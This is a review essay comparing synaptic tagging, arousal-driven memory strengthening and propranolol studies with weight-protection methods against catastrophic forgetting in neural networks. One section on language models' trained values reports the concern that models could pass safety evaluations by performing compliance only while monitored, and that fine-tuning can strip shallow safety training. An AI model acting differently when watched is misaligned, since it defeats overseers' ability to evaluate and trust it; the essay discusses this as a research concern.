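# Importance-weighted consolidation in synapses and in neural network weights

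## What it means to protect a synapse or a weight

Consolidation turns a recent, fragile change in a synapse, a memory or a network weight into a lasting one. It is usually selective. People remember a car accident but not the forty uneventful drives before it. Similarly, some machine-learning methods restrain changes to the weights that mattered most for a network's earlier tasks and leave the rest free to change. Consolidation is "importance-weighted" when a synapse or weight gets more protection the more it matters to earlier learning.

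Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers came to the idea from different problems, which overlap less than you might expect from the shared vocabulary. Neuroscientists want to know how a memory can outlast the molecules that hold it, while engineers want to train a network on something new without losing what it could do before.

### What a synapse stores and what a weight stores

A synapse is the junction through which one neuron influences another. Its strength is the size of the response that a signal from the first neuron produces in the second, and experience changes this strength. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, give the example of a brain circuit that receives a tone followed by food. At first the tone produces no output. After enough pairings it does, while a different tone still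 produces none. The memory consists of all the changes in synaptic strength that cause this new behavior. Each synapse holds a small part of that memory, and probably parts of others.

Most neuroscientists accept this picture, though the proof is incomplete. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, describe an experiment in which researchers taught animals to fear stimulation of an auditory pathway, abolished the fear by weakening its synapses, and restored the fear by strengthening them again. They also describe a result that fits the picture badly, in which RNA taken from trained sea snails made untrained snails react more strongly to touch. They think that synaptic change clearly contributes to storing memories, but that it is still unclear whether a memory lasts because the altered synaptic strengths persist.

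A weight in an artificial neural network is much simpler than a synapse. It is one number, which multiplies the signal passing from one unit to the next. It contributes to many of the things the network can do, as a synapse does, but unlike a synapse it holds no record of its past. A weight of 0.37 is the same whether ten thousand training examples pushed it there or it started there at random. Synapses have elaborate internal chemistry, and Zenke and Laborieux argue that a synapse needs some such internal state to regulate how easily its strength changes. Anyone who wants to protect a weight has to supply that extra information from outside.

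### How training on task B erases task A

Training starts from a measure of error. The loss is a single number for how badly a network does on a set of examples, and lower is better. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way,

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient,

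and repeats this many times over. The usual picture is a landscape with one dimension per weight and the loss as height, so that training is a walk downhill. The landscape depends on the examples, however. When the task changes, the same weights sit on different terrain, and a step down on the new terrain may be a step up on the old.

An example with two weights shows the damage. Suppose task A has the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and task B has the loss (w₁ − 3)². Starting from zero, training on A takes both weights to 1, where the loss on A is 0. Training on B then takes w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, since B does not depend on it. The loss on B is now 0, but the loss on A is back to 4, its value before any training. Setting w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would have solved both tasks, but gradient descent on B alone does not lead there because B's loss does not take A into account.

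Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of earlier abilities when a network is trained on something new. A standard demonstration, split MNIST, divides images of handwritten digits into five tasks, first telling zeros from ones, then twos from threes, and so on. In the results that Zenke and Laborieux reproduce, accuracy on zeros and ones is close to 100% after the first task and falls nearly to chance (50%) after the second.

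The severity of this forgetting surprised researchers. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*). Three years later, as French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, McCloskey and Cohen thoroughly trained a simple network on the seventeen sums that involve adding one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9. Training it on new material then abruptly wiped out much of what it had learned. People forget far more gradually when they learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables.

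The same network has enough room for all ten digits, since it learns them without trouble when the examples are mixed together. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) attributes the interference between tasks to shared weights, and it would not occur if each task had its own. But van de Ven and colleagues point out that sharing also lets one task help with the next, as knowing the piano helps with the violin, so a separate network for every task would lose that benefit.

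Freezing all the weights would also end forgetting, but the network could then learn nothing more. This is the stability–plasticity dilemma, in which the same synapses or weights must be stable enough to keep old learning and plastic enough to take in new learning. A retention score therefore means little without a measure of new learning. Van de Ven and colleagues compare a network that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one with a rigid network that scores the reverse; both average 50%. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) distinguishes stability from immutability, since a learner must also be able to revise what it knows. It also notes a separate failure in which earlier learning makes a system progressively less able to learn. Some forgetting can even be necessary. The Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, can hold about 0.138 random patterns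 per unit, and beyond that limit it loses the ability to recall any of them. Letting old patterns fade keeps it below the limit.

### Fading and overwriting

A video cassette can lose its recording of a wedding in two ways. Its magnetic coating deteriorates over the years, even if the tape never leaves its box, or somebody records over it. Each problem needs its own protection. Cool, dry storage slows the deterioration, and snapping off the small plastic tab on the cassette's edge stops anyone recording over the wedding.

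Memory researchers draw a similar distinction between decay and interference. *Survival of the Fittest* (2019) describes decay, in its traditional sense, as the passive and gradual loss of a memory's physical basis through disuse, and interference as the result of competing mental activity. Newer theories blur this distinction by treating some decay as an active process that clears out obsolete memories, but it is still clear enough to show that brains and networks differ in this respect.

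A synapse faces both threats, fading and overwriting. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman cite half-lives of two to five days for most synaptic proteins. Raman and O'Leary (2021), in *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change*, note that connections in many brain circuits are substantially remodelled over hours to days, mostly without any learning. Stored weights do not fade, so a model left on a disk for ten years keeps the weights it had. Some training recipes shrink weights on purpose, but only while training runs. The threat to an ordinary network is therefore overwriting, and engineers can learn rather little about preventing it from a biological mechanism that keeps synaptic changes from fading.

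People use the word "consolidation" for protection against either decay or interference, which hides the difference between them. Even within research on movement skills, *The decay and consolidation of effector-independent motor memories* (2022) uses it for protection against decay, while *Mechanisms of offline motor learning at a microscale of seconds* (2020) uses it for improvement during rest and for resistance to interference. In *Terminological and Epistemological Issues in Current Memory Research*, Hardt and Sossin (2020) would rather drop the word and speak of forming a long-term memory that can resist "a certain class of interferences", which at least prompts readers to ask which class.

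The clearest evidence that a synapse can have one of the two protections without the other comes from an experiment on rats by Abraham, Logan and colleagues (2002), reported in *Induction and Experience-Dependent Consolidation of Stable Long-Term Potentiation Lasting Months*. They used electrodes to produce long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in synaptic strength after intense activity, in part of the hippocampus, a region that many kinds of new memory depend on. After five short bursts of stimulation, the increase was either slight or gone within 48 hours. Fifty bursts largely prevented this decay. Eight of twelve rats kept a stable increase for at least six weeks, and one rat in the study still had a measurable increase after a year.

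The same team then gave rats with stable LTP repeated sessions in a large box with companions and a changing set of objects. The LTP reversed when the sessions began 14 days after the stimulation, but persisted when they began at 90 days. At two weeks, then, the change could last in a quiet cage but could not survive repeated new experience. The electrodes recorded the summed response of many synapses, so the experiment does not show that new learning altered the same synapses that the stimulation had strengthened. Losing LTP is also not the same as losing a memory, because such enriched surroundings do not necessarily erase memories that depend on the hippocampus (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019).

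Sometimes a memory gains both protections at the same time. An, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Contamination of Engram Coactivity Networks During Forgetting*, trained mice to remember the locations of two objects and tested them a day later. Mice left alone after training remembered the locations, but mice that explored a novel chamber for half an hour up to two hours after training did not. Exploration at four hours did no harm. Similarly, a drug that blocks protein synthesis destroyed the memory when given one hour after training but not at four. Whatever new proteins do for a memory in those first hours, by four hours the memory could also withstand exploration of the novel chamber.

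Such a memory can still be vulnerable to some kinds of interference. Yotsumoto, Watanabe and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidated learning can be susceptible to gradually-developing interference in prolonged motor learning*, had nine people practise one finger-tapping sequence for eight sessions, until they stopped improving. Earlier studies had counted such skills as consolidated after four to six hours. For the next eight sessions the volunteers practised a new sequence and then the old one, and their performance on the old one dropped for several days before it recovered. Other groups, who practised the sequences in different combinations, showed no such drop. The groups were small, but it seems reasonable to treat resistance to one kind of later learning, at one time, as weak evidence of resistance to another.

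### Four questions, and the problem of trained values

Four questions put a slice of rat brain and a language model on a comparable footing.

1. What carries the mark? It may be a synaptic tag, a temporary local state of a recently active synapse, or a number that a program stores alongside each weight.
2. What signal sets the mark? Strong activity, emotional arousal and a calculated sensitivity are all candidates, and each may track real importance well or badly.
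3. What does the mark do to later change? It may only help a new change to last, like the cool cupboard. Or it may make the change harder to undo, like the missing tab; an importance penalty does this by adding a charge to the loss for moving weights that mattered before.
4. What did the researchers measure? Synaptic strength, the survival of a structure, accuracy on an old task and behaviour in a test are different things, and success on one does not guarantee success on the others.

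The last question matters most when what is worth protecting is hard to observe. Neuroscientists mostly infer memory from behaviour, and they can be wrong. *Forgotten memory storage and retrieval in Drosophila* (2023) reports that, in fruit flies, a memory that seemed lost three days after interfering training came back with mild retraining, but by eight days it no longer did. A failed test on day three would have wrongly suggested that nothing of the memory remained.

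Language models often have trained values worth protecting, which are dispositions acquired in training, such as refusing harmful requests or admitting uncertainty. The term implies nothing about inner experience. A disposition covers what a model would do across a huge range of situations, most of which nobody will ever try. A behavioural test can sample only a small fraction of them, for example by sending the model several hundred harmful requests and counting the refusals.

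Such a count can mislead even when it is accurate. A model's outputs may shift when a prompt contains signs of a test, and *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) warns that models could pass safety evaluations by performing compliance and be safe only while someone is monitoring them. A good score is also weak evidence that the behaviour will survive further training. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites work that describes the effects of current safety training as a shallow wrapper that suppresses dangerous outputs but leaves the underlying capabilities in place. Fine-tuning (additional training on a narrower set of examples) can easily bring those outputs back. Two models could both refuse 98 requests in 100, yet a brief round of fine-tuning could make one stop refusing and barely affect the other.

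This limits what protecting weights could achieve even if it worked perfectly. A penalty on moving important weights would help to preserve whatever produced the refusals in the examples used to calculate importance, whether that was a broad disposition against causing harm or a habit of refusing requests that look like test questions.

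## Synaptic tagging and capture in hippocampal slices

Long-term potentiation (LTP) has an early and a late form. Early LTP fades within a few hours and develops normally even when a drug stops the neuron from making proteins. Late LTP lasts many hours, and sometimes months in a living animal, but the same drugs usually prevent it.

LTP strengthens only the synapses that were stimulated, so the new proteins must somehow take effect at those synapses and not at their neighbors. But a neuron makes many of its proteins in the cell body, which may be hundreds of microns from the synapse that needs them. A single neuron in CA1, the part of the hippocampus where most of these experiments take place, can also have more than 10,000 synapses.

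In *Synaptic tagging and long-term potentiation* (1997), Uwe Frey and Richard Morris proposed that strong activity has two separate effects. It leaves a short-lived tag at each active synapse, without requiring new proteins, and it prompts the neuron to make plasticity-related proteins, which spread widely through the cell. Only tagged synapses capture these proteins, and capturing them makes the potentiation last.

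### Two inputs to the same neurons

Frey and Morris kept slices of rat hippocampus alive in a dish. They placed two stimulating electrodes, S1 and S2, so that each activated its own set of incoming fibres, and recorded from a population of CA1 neurons that both sets contact. To track how strongly the neurons responded to each input, they gave occasional test pulses and measured the slope of the summed electrical response as a percentage of its value before the experiment began.

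They induced LTP with short trains of rapid pulses. Barco, Lopez de Armentia and Alarcon (2008), in *Synapse-specific stabilization of plasticity processes*, describe the usual protocol, in which one train at 100 pulses per second ("weak" stimulation) produces early LTP and three or four such trains ("strong" stimulation) produce late LTP.

In the most surprising experiment, Frey and Morris stimulated S1 strongly, waited 35 minutes and added anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein synthesis. After another 25 minutes they stimulated S2 strongly. S2 developed late LTP, even though late LTP depends on new proteins and the drug was blocking their synthesis. In control slices, where S1 had received no strong stimulation, the potentiation at S2 faded in under four hours, as expected of early LTP.

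Even without the drug, weak stimulation of S2 led to late LTP if strong stimulation of S1 came first. However, the effect of a still weaker train at S2 normally disappeared within an hour, and strong stimulation of S1 did not prolong it.

A year later, Frey and Morris (1998) reversed the order in *Weak before strong*, stimulating S2 weakly before stimulating S1 strongly. When the gap was five minutes or an hour, the potentiation at S2 lasted. The effect was weaker at two hours, and at four hours the potentiation did not last. It also did not last when they blocked protein synthesis during the strong stimulation of S1.

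| Strong stimulation of S1 | Stimulation of S2 | LTP at S2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Strong, with anisomycin | Early only |
| One hour before | Strong, with anisomycin | Late |
| None | Weak | Early only |
| Before | Weak | Late |
| Five minutes or one hour after | Weak | Late |
| Four hours after | Weak | Early only |

### Why the results need both a tag and a shared supply

Given the 1997 result, S2 must have used proteins that the neurons made in response to activity at S1. S2 would have received none of these proteins if the cell had sent each new protein only to the synapses whose activity prompted it. If each synapse had instead made its own supply on the spot, anisomycin would have prevented late LTP at S2.

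Strong stimulation of S1 does not strengthen S2 by itself, so a shared supply of proteins is not enough. Synapses at S2 also need some activity of their own. The proteins may reach every synapse and lower the threshold for lasting change, so that weaker stimulation of any synapse then produces late LTP. This "sensitisation" hypothesis needs no tag, and it can explain all the results in the 1997 paper. It cannot explain a rescue in which the weak stimulation came first, because the threshold was still normal at that point. The weak stimulation must have left something behind at S2 that was still there an hour later.

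Barco and colleagues call these weak-before-strong experiments arguably the strongest evidence for tagging. Several laboratories have repeated them in the hippocampus, and a similar effect occurs in cultured neurons of the sea slug *Aplysia*. Sensitisation may still play a part, since the rescue is generally more robust when the strong stimulation comes first.

A slice, however, has little spontaneous activity, has lost the fibres that normally bring in dopamine and similar chemicals, and runs low on plasticity-related proteins as it rests in the dish. If these proteins are plentiful in an intact brain, capture would hardly matter there. Shires, da Silva and colleagues (2012), in *Synaptic tagging and capture in the living rat*, tested for capture in anaesthetised rats, with a stimulating electrode on each side of the brain to activate two independent inputs to the same region. Anisomycin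 cut the potentiation after strong stimulation to about three hours, and earlier strong stimulation of the other input restored late LTP. In a separate experiment without drugs, weak stimulation alone gave about three hours of potentiation in eleven rats. In another eleven, the potentiation lasted longer because strong stimulation of the other input followed. It was smaller than the potentiation that strong stimulation produces directly, but still clearly above baseline after four to five hours.

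So capture also occurs in living rats. It is less certain whether proteins are scarce in an alert animal, because the rats had typically spent five or six hours under anaesthesia before the stimulation. Shires and colleagues compare this period to the rest that experimenters give slices to lower protein levels.

### What the tag might be

The two-pathway experiments show what a tag does but do not identify it. Barco and colleagues take three criteria for any candidate from earlier work by Martin and Kosik: it must be local, ideally confined to one synapse; it must be temporary; and it must be able to interact with the newly made proteins or the RNA that encodes them.

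Researchers estimate the synaptic tag's lifetime from the longest gap between weak and strong stimulation at which a rescue still works. By this estimate, the tag lasts one to two hours after weak stimulation, while the supply of proteins stays useful for perhaps two to three hours after strong stimulation. Barco and colleagues note that the slices were below body temperature, so both figures may differ in a living brain. Bin Ibrahim, Wang and Sajikumar (2024), in *Synapses tagged, memories kept*, report that activating ryanodine receptors, which release calcium from stores inside the cell, extends the tag's lifetime to about four hours.

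In 2008 the leading candidate for the tag was protein kinase A, an enzyme that modifies other proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them. Drugs that activate it can set a tag, and drugs that inhibit it or stop it from attaching to its usual places in the cell prevent capture. The 2024 list also includes another such enzyme, CaMKII, as well as a receptor for growth factors, certain glutamate receptors and the actin filaments that give a synapse its shape. None has been confirmed as the tag. Many of these molecules have other roles in LTP, so a drug that removes the tag may also disrupt other processes. Bin Ibrahim and colleagues think the tag is probably a state of the whole synapse, involving a complex of several proteins, and that looking for a single tag molecule may be a mistake.

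The best recent evidence concerns CaMKII. In *Dissecting the molecular triggers of early and late long-term potentiation*, Wang, Schweizer and colleagues (2026) used light to make connected neurons in cultured rat slices fire in close succession, which normally produces LTP. In some neurons, the light also switched on an inhibitor of CaMKII. These neurons showed no potentiation after 25 minutes, but their inputs were stronger three days later. When light activated CaMKII on its own, the synapses strengthened within minutes, but the gain was gone by the next day.

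They then compared the stimulated inputs with unstimulated inputs to the same neurons. After three days, only the stimulated inputs were stronger when CaMKII was working. Blocking CaMKII removed the difference between the two sets, and the potentiation seemed to have spread to synapses in general. This is expected if the cell makes its proteins but the tags are missing. The comparison used six to eight cultures per condition and had a p-value of 0.044, so it needs repeating.

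If these results hold up, they support the idea of a tag but undermine part of the account built around it. Late LTP is usually described as early LTP made permanent, but Wang and colleagues obtained late LTP without detectable early LTP. At least in this preparation, late LTP seems to develop in parallel with early LTP, and CaMKII determines where the lasting change ends up.

### PKMζ, KIBRA and the problem of turnover

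The tag lasts two hours, and the captured proteins break down within days, so the cell has to replace them. For a memory to last a year, something must keep directing the replacements to the same synapses long after the tag has gone.

The best-known proposal involves PKMζ, an enzyme that remains active once the cell has made it. Bin Ibrahim and colleagues describe it as a plasticity-related protein that keeps extra glutamate receptors in place at potentiated synapses. It is necessary for LTP but not for long-term depression, the lasting weakening of a synapse. *Molecular Constraints on Synaptic Tagging and Maintenance of Long-Term Potentiation* (Smolen, Baxter and Byrne, 2012) presents a mathematical model in which PKMζ has a half-life of only 35 minutes but persists at tagged synapses because it promotes its own production there.

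Much of the early evidence came from ZIP, a peptide designed to inhibit PKMζ. ZIP abolished established LTP when applied hours after stimulation, and it erased several kinds of long-term memory when given to trained animals. But Volk, Bachman and colleagues (2013), in *PKM-ζ is not required for hippocampal synaptic plasticity, learning and memory*, bred mice without the enzyme. These mice had normal LTP, and ZIP still reversed it, so ZIP must have been acting on something else.

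Defenders of PKMζ replied that mice born without the enzyme may come to rely on a substitute. In *Compensation for PKMζ in long-term potentiation and spatial long-term memory in mutant mice*, Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2016) found that a closely related enzyme increased in the mutants after LTP. Blocking this enzyme disrupted late LTP and spatial memory in the mutants but not in normal mice. Blocking PKMζ synthesis disrupted both only in normal mice. These results support a role for PKMζ in normal animals, but they don't show that ZIP acts specifically on it.

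The same laboratory later studied KIBRA, a protein that binds PKMζ and could anchor it. In *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory* (2024), Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues used two compounds that block this binding. Both disrupted established late LTP and spatial memory without measurably changing ordinary synaptic transmission. Neither worked in mice that lacked PKMζ, whereas ZIP had. The compounds also disrupted month-old memories, by which time the original PKMζ molecules would have been replaced many times. On this account, the synapse stays strong because KIBRA and PKMζ hold each other in place even as individual molecules are replaced.

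The dispute has narrowed but is not resolved. Wang and colleagues found that ZIP, added three hours after stimulation, prevented late LTP in their cultures, while a scrambled version of the peptide had no effect. The scrambled version is a good control for general toxicity, but it does not show that ZIP acts on PKMζ without affecting related enzymes. Mutant mice that lack PKMζ can still remember, so the enzyme looks like one way to maintain a synapse rather than the only one.

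### How much depends on new proteins

A more basic objection concerns the drugs that block protein synthesis. *Long-Lasting LTP Requires Neither Repeated Trains for Its Induction Nor Protein Synthesis* (2012) reports long-lasting LTP after a single train, with protein synthesis blocked. It also cites work in which anisomycin, at doses that impair memory, severely depressed electrical activity in the rat hippocampus. The drug might therefore impair memory by suppressing neural activity, regardless of its effect on protein synthesis.

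*Protein synthesis and consolidation of memory-related synaptic changes* (2015) suggests why laboratories disagree. Blocking protein synthesis did not prevent very stable LTP in standard slices. It prevented such LTP only under conditions that had probably depleted the neurons' existing proteins, and even then, inducing LTP at another input beforehand removed the effect. Fonseca, Nägerl and Bonhoeffer (2006), in *Neuronal activity determines the protein synthesis dependence of long-term potentiation*, had already found that even early LTP can require protein synthesis, depending on how active the synapses are.

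These findings undermine the simple rule that early LTP never needs new proteins and late LTP always does, but they are weaker evidence against the idea of a shared protein supply. A neuron that already has enough proteins can stabilise a synapse without making more, and a depleted one can use proteins made in response to another input. Stabilisation depends on the proteins being available while the synapse is ready to use them.

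Gall, Le and Lynch (2026), in *The how and why for multiple forms of hippocampal LTP*, attribute much of the long argument over mechanisms to the assumption that LTP is a single phenomenon. The same CA1 synapses can produce different forms of LTP, depending on the pattern of pulses and the animal's sex. Tagging experiments mostly use long, rapid trains, which differ from the brief bursts that neurons tend to fire during learning. The two-pathway result is secure, but it doesn't show that every lasting synaptic change depends on capture.

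### Does capture protect against later change?

The results so far concern decay. In the two-pathway experiments, S2 receives only test pulses after its stimulation, and researchers measure only whether its strength lasts. An importance penalty, by contrast, protects weights from being overwritten.

The nearest test in slices is depotentiation, in which slow, repetitive stimulation reverses recent LTP. Bin Ibrahim and colleagues describe experiments in which slow stimulation within five minutes of LTP erased the potentiation and reset the tag, but had no such effect at 10 or 15 minutes. Gall and colleagues put the vulnerable period for LTP induced by brief bursts at 10 to 30 minutes, while the synapse reorganises its actin filaments. Slow stimulation after capture has no effect on late LTP.

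New proteins seem to contribute to this resistance. *Regulation of Hippocampal Synaptic Plasticity by cAMP-dependent Protein Kinase and Protein Synthesis* (Woo, 2003) reports that several bursts of rapid stimulation gave synapses in mouse slices an "immunity" to depotentiation that required protein synthesis. One form developed quickly, relied on proteins made near the synapse and covered only the stimulated input. Another developed slowly, relied on gene transcription and extended across the whole cell.

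This is the best evidence that the mechanisms of late LTP protect against something other than decay. But the cell-wide form of protection is a poor match for importance weighting, because it isn't limited to the synapses that triggered it. Slow stimulation is also a rough model of new learning. Abraham, Logan and colleagues found that a richer environment reversed two-week-old LTP in rats, long past the age at which slow stimulation can reverse it in a slice.

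Captured synapses can still change. An input cannot be potentiated again for a while after early LTP, but it can once it has reached late LTP. If anything, stabilising the old change frees the synapse to take on a new one, whereas a penalty on an important network weight makes further change harder. The shared proteins also do not favour strengthening over weakening. Barco and colleagues describe "cross-capture", in which strong stimulation that potentiates one input supplies the proteins that make a weakening at another input last.

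New learning can weaken old potentiation by competing for proteins. In *Competing for Memory*, Fonseca, Nägerl and colleagues (2004) reduced protein synthesis in hippocampal slices and then produced late LTP at a second input. This weakened the potentiation already present at the first input, although the two inputs were independent. Fonseca and colleagues called this competitive maintenance. Barco and colleagues infer that capture may be reversible, with proteins moving from stabilised synapses to their neighbours.

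Synapses potentiated earlier sometimes win the competition for proteins. Bin Ibrahim and colleagues describe experiments in which these synapses left too little protein for those potentiated later. When three inputs were active at once, sometimes none of them reached late LTP. The experimental conditions partly caused these shortages, and a healthy neuron may seldom run so low on proteins. Still, they show that a synapse can lose strength because another synapse needed the same proteins, a form of forgetting with no counterpart in an ordinary neural network.

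On this evidence, capture mainly protects a synaptic change from decay. It also makes the change somewhat harder to reverse in the first hours, but it is not known to guarantee that the change will survive what the animal learns a month later.

Synaptic tagging and capture also selects synapses in a way that no importance penalty would. A weakly stimulated synapse keeps its new strength if strong activity arrives elsewhere on the neuron within an hour or so, and loses it otherwise, even though the synapse's own contribution is the same in both cases. Importance here depends partly on timing, and the signal for it need not come from another synapse of the same kind. Dopamine, which the brain releases in response to novel or significant events, can increase the supply of plasticity-related proteins. This may be why an unremarkable memory sometimes lasts when something new happens around the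 same time.

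## Emotional arousal, the amygdala and the strengthening of memories

Emotional arousal affects which memories last, partly because people pay more attention to events that upset or excite them. Arousal also changes how the brain processes an experience in the minutes and hours afterwards. Much of this later effect depends on the basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe that responds to arousal and modulates how strongly other regions store a memory.

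### From arousal to storage

During an arousing event, the adrenal glands release adrenaline and cortisol (corticosterone in rats) into the blood. Adrenaline barely enters the brain, but it excites the vagus nerve, which activates the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of neurons in the brainstem. These neurons release noradrenaline (norepinephrine) through fibres that reach most of the brain and supply the amygdala heavily. Tully and Bolshakov (2010), in *Emotional enhancement of memory*, describe experiments in which a footshock raised noradrenaline in the rat amygdala to about 75% above its resting level. Rats that released more noradrenaline during training remembered the training better a day later.

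The effects of cortisol-like hormones on memory seem to depend on this noradrenaline. Chen, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Basolateral amygdala activation enhances object recognition memory by inhibiting anterior insular cortex*, mention an earlier experiment in which such a hormone, infused into the prefrontal cortex of rats, improved their memory for an object. Propranolol, a β-blocker, blocks one of the two main classes of noradrenaline receptor, and infusing it into the basolateral amygdala eliminated the improvement.

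The amygdala then influences memory storage in other brain regions. Noradrenaline in the basolateral amygdala promotes LTP in the hippocampus and raises hippocampal levels of Arc, a protein involved in synaptic plasticity. Noradrenaline also acts on the hippocampus directly. Tully and Bolshakov describe work in which it produced LTP when paired with mild electrical stimulation, but not when applied alone. A synapse therefore had to be active to be strengthened, as in tagging and capture.

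Some researchers doubt that the amygdala is central. In *Peripherally-administered amphetamine induces plasticity in medial prefrontal cortex and nucleus accumbens* (2023), McDonald, Hong and colleagues gave rats amphetamine once a day for ten days. Amphetamine can improve memory when given after training. Neurons in two other brain regions grew extra branches, even in rats with extensive amygdala damage. This is weak evidence by itself, because each group had only two or three rats and the analysis counted the two halves of each brain as separate subjects. But the same laboratory had previously found that rats with large amygdala lesions still benefited from a memory-improving treatment given after training on a navigation task. Arousal may well strengthen memories through several routes, some of which bypass the amygdala.

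### Why researchers give the drug after training

A rat given a stimulant before training may remember more simply because it was more alert. If the drug is given after training, it cannot change what the rat noticed, and it will have worn off by a test a day later. Any difference in memory must then come from something that happened between training and the test.

Many experiments of this kind use footshocks or make rats swim to safety. Common measures of memory include how long a rat freezes in fear, so a more fearful rat can appear to have a better memory. Barsegyan, McGaugh and Roozendaal (2014), in *Noradrenergic activation of the basolateral amygdala modulates the consolidation of object-in-context recognition*, avoided this problem by using a task that gave the rats nothing to fear.

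The researchers let each rat explore two identical objects in one box, then two identical objects of another kind in a second box with different walls and bedding. The objects were light bulbs and glass vials. Immediately afterwards, the researchers infused a drug or saline into the basolateral amygdala on both sides of the brain, through tubes implanted at least ten days earlier. The next day they put the rat back in one of the boxes for three minutes with one object of each kind. The rat had explored both kinds before, but only one of them in that box. Rats prefer novelty, so a rat that remembered which object belonged where would spend longer on the misplaced one. The score was the difference between the times spent on the two objects, as a percentage of the total, so a rat with no memory of the pairing would score about zero.

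Three minutes in each box is normally too short to form a lasting memory, so the test could show whether noradrenaline improved it. The 13 rats given saline scored at chance. The 12 rats given 0.3 micrograms of noradrenaline averaged about 1.3 standard deviations above chance, and the 15 given 1.0 microgram averaged about 0.7. Rats given 3.0 micrograms showed no reliable preference. Only the smallest dose produced significantly higher scores than saline.

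Other rats spent ten minutes in each box, long enough to form a lasting memory, and then received saline or propranolol. Those given saline remembered the pairings, but all three doses of propranolol (0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 micrograms, given to groups of nine or ten rats) lowered the scores. This suggests that the rats' own noradrenaline contributed to storage, even in a task with little emotion.

The experiment is good evidence that noradrenaline in this region affects storage. The noradrenaline results also show that more noradrenaline does not always produce a stronger memory. So if arousal measures importance, memory strength does not simply increase with it.

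The effect is not universal. Tully and Bolshakov cite mice that cannot make noradrenaline but learn to fear normally, perhaps because they compensate during development. They also cite a study in which propranolol after training left rats' fear memories intact. In *Effects of Propranolol, a β-noradrenergic Antagonist, on Memory Consolidation and Reconsolidation*, Villain, Benkahoul and colleagues (2016) found that propranolol affected consolidation in mice on tasks without an unpleasant element, but not on more aversive ones. This result fits poorly with a theory about emotional memories, though aversive training may leave so strong a memory that blocking one contributor makes little difference.

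### Quieting the insular cortex

Chen and colleagues looked for changes in the insular cortex, one of the regions that the basolateral amygdala influences. The insular cortex helps rats recognise objects, and in people its front part belongs to a network that responds to striking events and directs attention towards them. The team traced nerve fibres with viruses and found that the basolateral amygdala sends many fibres to the front of the rat insula and few to the back.

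They then trained rats for three minutes on a simpler task, recognising an object regardless of its location, and infused 1.0 microgram of noradrenaline into the basolateral amygdala. A day later the 11 treated rats preferred a new object to the old one, while seven rats given saline scored at chance. The researchers examined other rats' brains an hour after the infusion. Noradrenaline had reduced the number of neurons with a marker of recent activity in the front of the insula but not the back, and only in rats that had just been trained.

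This could have been a side effect, so the researchers also quieted the front of the insula directly by infusing muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons, one hour after training. The 10 rats that received muscimol remembered the object the next day, while the 11 that received saline did not (p = 0.03 for the difference). This is surprising because the same kind of drug usually harms memory when infused into the hippocampus or amygdala after training.

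Chen and colleagues suggest that a quieter insula makes an animal less likely to turn its attention to new things, which would protect the recent memory from interference. If so, arousal would partly protect memories against overwriting as well as fading. However, they gave the rats nothing new to learn between training and test, so they did not test this idea. The proposed protection would temporarily reduce new learning in general, whereas an importance penalty restrains particular weights for as long as training uses it. The quieting is also not necessary for a lasting memory, since ten minutes of training produced one without it.

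### β-blockers in people

In 1994 Cahill and colleagues gave volunteers 40 mg of propranolol or a placebo, and an hour later showed them slides that told a story. In the emotional version, a car hits a boy and surgeons struggle to reattach his severed legs. In the neutral version, the boy watches a hospital drill. In a surprise test a week later, the propranolol group remembered the emotional story worse than the placebo group did, though this comparison involved only 19 people. Propranolol did not impair memory of the neutral story.

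Attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. Van Stegeren, Everaerd and Cahill (1998), in *Memory for emotional events*, found the same impairment with propranolol but none with nadolol, a β-blocker that does not readily enter the brain. This suggests that propranolol works through receptors in the brain rather than by calming the body. But O'Carroll, Drysdale and colleagues, in *Memory for emotional material*, gave 36 people propranolol, nadolol or a placebo and found no difference in memory between the groups a week later. Both drugs lowered blood pressure, and all three groups remembered the emotional part of the story best.

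In *Propranolol's effects on the consolidation and reconsolidation of long-term emotional memory* (2013), Lonergan, Olivera-Figueroa and colleagues pooled ten experiments with a total of 259 healthy people. Those on propranolol remembered 0.44 standard deviations less emotional material than those on placebo (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the placebo group remembered more than the average person on propranolol. The effect is moderate and its size is uncertain, but it is probably not a fluke of Cahill's small sample.

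A bigger problem is that people in almost all these experiments took the drug 60 to 90 minutes before learning, so it was already active while they watched the slides. It could have made the story less upsetting, leaving them with a less emotional experience to store. The experiments therefore lack the main advantage of the rat studies, which could separate a drug's effect on storage from its effect on the original experience.

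There is little evidence of an effect on storage from the few experiments that tried to separate it from the effect on encoding. Van Stegeren, Everaerd and Gooren (2002), in *The effect of beta-adrenergic blockade after encoding on memory*, gave people a beta blocker just before showing them slides, so that it would act mostly afterwards, and found no change in memory. *Consolidation and reconsolidation are impaired by oral propranolol* (2017) reports that propranolol impaired memory when people took it before learning but not when they took it after.

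*Fighting against fear* (Elsey, 2020) describes the most direct comparison. Each of 75 volunteers took one pill an hour before a distressing 12-minute film and another within five minutes of its end. Twenty-five people received propranolol in the first pill, 25 received it in the second, and the rest received only placebos. Taking propranolol before the film made it less upsetting to watch. There was no strong evidence that either timing changed later intrusive memories, distress or factual recall. However, the film had little lasting effect on anyone, so there was little for the drug to reduce.

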